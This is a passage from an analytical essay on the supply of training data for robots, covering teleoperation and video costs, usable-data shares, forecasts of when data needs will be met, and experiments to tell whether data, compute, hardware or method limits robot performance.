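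At about 7 yuan to the dollar, the total is $85 to $115 an hour, close to Wing's figure of over $100 for teleoperation. That is surprising, since the main attraction of human video is its low price. The expert may have meant footage made to one customer's specifications. JD.com says it has cut its processing costs by 60%, and developers who train on video without hand tracking can skip some of the work.

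Teleoperation costs more than the operator's wage suggests, because a robot produces very little usable data in a day. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, a July 2026 analysis in the newsletter Inside China's Machine, estimates the cost from figures published by AgiBot and the humanoid maker Leju. At a busy AgiBot station, a robot recorded about 200 clips a day. Clips in AgiBot's public dataset average 10.7 seconds, which makes about 36 minutes of data. The whole facility, with about 100 robots, averaged only 6.6 minutes per robot a day, probably because of repairs, changes of scene and missing staff.

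| Cost of one usable hour, in yuan | Busy station | Facility average |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's labour | 265–416 | 1,431–2,244 |
| Wear on a 308,100-yuan robot over three years | 473 | 2,555 |
| Total | 740–890 | 3,990–4,800 |

The totals are about $105 to $125 at the busy station and $570 to $690 at the facility average. Neither includes premises, annotation or quality checks. The second total may be too high, because the average covers AgiBot's first nine months, when the facility was still growing. Data sellers charge 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour, so many of them may be losing money.

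### How much of the data is usable

For *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma and colleagues started with 104,289 hours of first-person video and kept 50,000, or 48%. They removed footage in which the hands were out of view, the estimated position of a hand or camera jumped, or the hands were idle for too long. They kept 98% of one source and 17% of another. The round total suggests that they also stopped when they had enough video, so the 48% probably doesn't reflect quality alone.

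Humanoid.guide reports a similar figure for the data company Objectways, where about half of submitted footage meets the company's requirements. JD.com reports that 95% of its data is valid, but it may be using a looser test. Text developers were stricter still. The robotics researcher Kyle Vedder recounts in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that removing repeated passages, cookie notices and other junk reduced one large web crawl from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes, about 12% of its original size.

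### A simple forecast

If the supply of data doubles at a steady rate, the time until it reaches a requirement is

t = T · log₂(R / (u · S)),

where R is the number of hours required, S the present supply, u the usable share and T the doubling time. Going from 5 million hours to a billion means growing 200-fold, which takes about 7.6 doublings. That is 3.8 years if the supply doubles every six months and 7.6 years if it doubles every year.

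The requirements in the table below mostly come from analogies with language models. Gao Jiyang, Xinghaitu's chief executive, told Gasgoo that the right amount was 1 to 10 million hours. The founder of the data platform Mifeng, who also runs AgiBot's data collection, puts it at about 100 million hours. Tan Ping, a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, said in November 2026 that it could be a billion hours (Fang, 2026, *具身智能训练面临数据瓶颈*, Caixin). The last row is one interpretation of the "billions of hours" that micro1's executives expect.

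The forecasts start from 5 million hours in December 2026 and treat all of them as usable. The last column assumes that companies add a constant 10 million hours a year, roughly what JD.com, Xinghaitu, micro1 and China Mobile would together collect if their plans succeed.

| Required hours | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 12 months | Constant 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | Mid-2027 | Late 2027 | Mid-2027 |
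| 100 million | Early 2029 | Early 2031 | Mid-2036 |
| 1 billion | Late 2030 | Mid-2034 | About 2126 |
| 10 billion | Mid-2032 | Late 2037 | About 3026 |

The requirement in the last row is 1,000 times the one in the first, but the dates in those rows are only five or ten years apart, depending on the doubling time. Under exponential growth, each factor of two in the requirement adds just one doubling time, so even a very poor estimate is tolerable. The same applies to errors in the supply. If only half the hours are usable, the date is delayed by six months or a year. Starting from Gasgoo's 500,000 hours instead of 5 million delays it by 1.7 or 3.3 years.

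The forecast is much more sensitive to whether growth stays exponential. With constant growth, reaching a billion hours takes a century.

### Whether supply will keep doubling

The best evidence for a six-month doubling time is the growth of Generalist's dataset, from 270,000 hours in November 2025 to over 500,000 in April 2026. At a steady exponential rate, that is a doubling about every 5.6 months.

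But a straight line fits two points equally well. In November 2025, Generalist said that it was adding over 10,000 hours a week and that the pace was increasing. About 22 weeks at 10,000 hours a week would have brought the total to 490,000, almost exactly what it reported. At that rate, the next doubling would take about a year and the one after that about two years.

JD.com's plan is also linear, with 5 million hours in the first year and 5 million in the second. Other pairs of figures suggest much faster growth but don't measure it properly. An NVIDIA-led study by Zheng and colleagues used 20,854 hours of human video in February 2026, and NVIDIA had a million hours by November. This would imply a doubling time of under two months, but the first figure covers only the video used for training, and NVIDIA may already have had far more. Total supply can also grow faster than any one company's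 because new companies keep starting to collect data.

Money will limit growth before the supply of people does. If the total number of recorded hours doubles every six months until it reaches a billion, companies will have to record 750 million hours in the final year. At micro1's average of 40 hours a month per contributor, that would take about 1.6 million people, several times as many as JD.com plans to recruit. At $100 an hour, it would cost $75 billion. Venture capitalists had invested nearly $12 billion in humanoid startups in 2026 by late November (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*).

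If processing became almost free and only the 100-yuan recording cost remained, the final year would cost about $11 billion. A billion hours by 2030 is therefore possible only if processing becomes far cheaper or robots start to earn a lot of money. The twelve-month doubling time looks safer for a long forecast, though it also requires spending to grow every year unless costs fall.

### Why reaching the required number may not end the shortage

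The forecast counts all hours together, but a developer may run short of one kind, most obviously robot data, while having plenty of another. At the rates in *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, recording JD.com's million hours of robot data in two years of 300 working days each would take about 2,800 robots if they were all as productive as the busy station, or about 15,000 at the facility average. China has enough robots, since The Standard reports that it shipped 23,000 humanoids in half a year. But a million robot hours would cost between $100 million and $700 million, and the recordings may not suit the hands of future robots.

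Hours can also grow much faster than variety. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,124 hours of skilled work, such as plumbing, sewing and watch repair, from 12,227 people, half of whom contributed about 21 minutes or less. *Egocentric-100K* has ten times as many hours but averages 7 hours per worker, so it shows only about 14,200 people. A forecaster who counts hours would treat the second dataset as ten times larger, although it covers only slightly more people.

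Even a dataset designed for variety becomes more repetitive as it grows. When Amirian and colleagues put their recordings in random order, only about 3% of the contributors appeared for the first time in the last tenth of the hours. At a training site in Shandong, operators repeat the same sequence of actions more than a thousand times in one setting.

No developer can train on the whole world's data either. NVIDIA kept nine-tenths of its collection to itself, and EconoTimes reports that buyers of custom footage often get exclusive rights. Companies also store data in different formats, though China plans to introduce a national standard in 2027. A developer with a million hours needs ten doublings to reach a billion, compared with 7.6 for the combined supply. The difference adds 1.2 years if data doubles every six months and 2.3 years if it doubles every twelve. Pooling data would help less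 than the totals suggest, because Chinese companies have spent heavily recording similar things.

Better methods work in the other direction by reducing the number of hours required. If the requirement halves every H years while the supply doubles every T years, the waiting time becomes

t = log₂(R / (u · S)) / (1/T + 1/H).

If supply doubles every year and the requirement halves every two years, the wait for the equivalent of a billion hours falls from 7.6 years to 5.1. Nobody has measured the requirement's halving time, H, for robots. Google DeepMind (2026) says its Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 model can adapt to an entirely new robot with a few hours of data. That is encouraging, but those hours are needed on top of pretraining, and much of what the model knows presumably comes from the larger pretraining datasets.

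### Whether data is the limit now

Generalist's November 2025 announcement has a section headed "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". Its evidence is the 270,000 hours of robot data the company had collected and the pace of collection. Generalist's smallest models soon stopped improving because of their size rather than a lack of data.

Other numbers in the same announcement suggest that data was still scarce. Generalist's computers could process 6.85 years of recordings per day of training, enough to go through all 270,000 hours in about four and a half days and a week's new recordings in four hours. The company could probably have trained on far more data than it had. Generalist also found that quality and variety mattered more than volume, so even with plenty of hours, it may not have had enough of the right ones.

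Most other people in the industry still describe data as the bottleneck. Goldberg points out that in teleoperation, eight hours of tedious work yields only eight hours of data. The Standard cites an industry source who says fewer than 5% of the humanoids shipped in China can do practical work on a production line, largely because of a shortage of good data. Oana Jinga, a co-founder of the warehouse-robot company Dexory, told Lichtenberg that the industry lacks enough data. Dexory sells data, and its robots scan shelves rather than handle objects, so Jinga's comment is weak evidence about dexterity.

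In August 2025, the leading models for robot manipulation used about 1% as much training compute as the largest AI models of any kind, according to Epoch AI. Many came from companies that also train much larger models, so Epoch AI reasoned that a lack of computers probably did not explain the gap. It suggested that scarce data and hardware problems limited how much compute robot developers could use effectively. If so, robots could improve quickly once those problems ease, because the computers already exist.

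The 1% figure includes the compute used to train any language or vision model that the robot model builds on. Counting only robot-specific training makes the gap far larger. The largest such effort Epoch AI identified used about 10²³ calculations, while xAI's chatbot model Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶, or 5,000 times as many.

This shows that developers weren't using much compute, but it doesn't show why. A developer might use little compute because it has little data, because its method stops improving, or because the model must be small enough to react quickly on the robot. Epoch AI based its conclusion about data on public comments and conversations with experts, not on an experiment. It also couldn't estimate the compute of many models, including Google's Gemini Robotics.

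The comparison is also more than a year old. Vedder writes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was pretrained partly on first-person video and teleoperation data and can control robots on basic tasks without further training. Under Epoch AI's counting rule, all of such a model's training compute counts toward the robot it runs, so the gap may have largely disappeared for the newest systems. Robot-specific training could still be a tiny part of that compute.

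Some companies already have more recordings than they have the computing power to use. This limit kept Ambi's published model and Xiaomi's scaling test to a fraction of each company's recordings. Prices also give reason to doubt that developers most need more hours of robot data. If they did, they should be willing to pay more than the data costs to produce, but sellers in China may be charging less than their costs. Public money complicates this comparison, because state-backed data centres can keep producing hours that private buyers wouldn't pay for in full. Buyers may also value varied data highly but have little use for another thousand repetitions of pouring a drink.

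The current kinds of data may also never be enough, however much is collected. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, considers the bet on teleoperation and first-person video reasonable but "very unproven", according to Scroll.in.

### Vedder's case for imitation followed by practice

Vedder agrees that robotics is short of data, calling it "science rich and data poor", but expects imitation to be only the first stage of the solution. Vedder argues from the history of language models, which developers first trained to imitate huge amounts of web text and then trained on smaller, carefully chosen sets of examples. Since 2024 developers have increasingly used reinforcement learning on problems such as maths and coding, and Vedder says this stage now takes most of the training compute.

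Each stage addressed a weakness of the one before. Collecting more web pages worked for years because new pages nearly always contained something the model hadn't seen. But imitation also taught models to give confident wrong answers, because a plausible guess resembles the right answer more than an admission of ignorance does. Scoring the final result penalises such guesses. Vedder thinks that robot models have a similar reliability problem, and that having people correct a robot by hand on every new task would be unworkable.

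The proposed remedy is to reproduce real situations in a conventional physics simulator, let the robot practise there, and transfer what it learns to the real machine. If this works, developers would still need recordings to give the model basic skills, but further gains would depend on accurate simulators and computing power. Forecasts based on total recorded hours would then predict too late an end to the data shortage, because robots could become reliable well before anyone had recorded a billion hours.

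One objection to training robots in simulation is that a simulated shirt only approximates a real one, whereas a language model can practise real maths problems on a computer. Developers are making progress on this. Docca (2026) reports in *Practice Makes Precise*, a post on NVIDIA's blog, that researchers now use simulation to teach robots to align gears, connect cables and assemble small parts. This is limited evidence about laundry or cooking, because NVIDIA sells simulation software and the tasks mostly involve rigid parts. Vedder is confident about the approach but presents it as an unsolved research problem.

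### How to tell which limit applies

Developers could settle much of this dispute by changing one input at a time and measuring how often the robot completes real tasks.

| Likely limit | What an experiment would show |
|---|---|
| Data | New, varied recordings raise success, while a larger model or longer training on the old recordings does not |
| Computing power | A larger model or longer training raises success on the same recordings, and the developer has recordings it cannot afford to use |
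| Hardware | A skilled person controlling the same robot, with only its sensors to go on, also fails |
| Method | A different training method raises success with the same recordings, robot and computing power |

The hardware test is probably the cheapest, since companies already employ people to control robots. If an operator can button a shirt using only the robot's own cameras and grippers, the hardware is capable of the task and the robot's failure comes from its model. If the operator fails too, another million demonstrations of people buttoning shirts may not help. The operator must not be able to see the robot directly, because that could hide a limit in its cameras.

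More than one row can apply at once. Xiaomi's robots improved both with more gripper data and with a larger model, so neither was the only limit. A developer in that position should compare what each improvement costs. If doubling the data costs $1 million and adds 6 percentage points, and a larger model adds the same amount for $200,000, the larger model is the better purchase, even though the robot would still benefit from more data.

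The result may also change with the amount of data. In *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, Dyna's robot learned to open a lockbox with a million hours of data, but at 100,000 hours the task would have seemed beyond the hardware or the method. An experiment that finds no benefit from more data therefore rules out a data limit only over the range tested. If a skilled operator had opened the lockbox with the same robot, that would have ruled out a hardware limit, though not a limit in the method.
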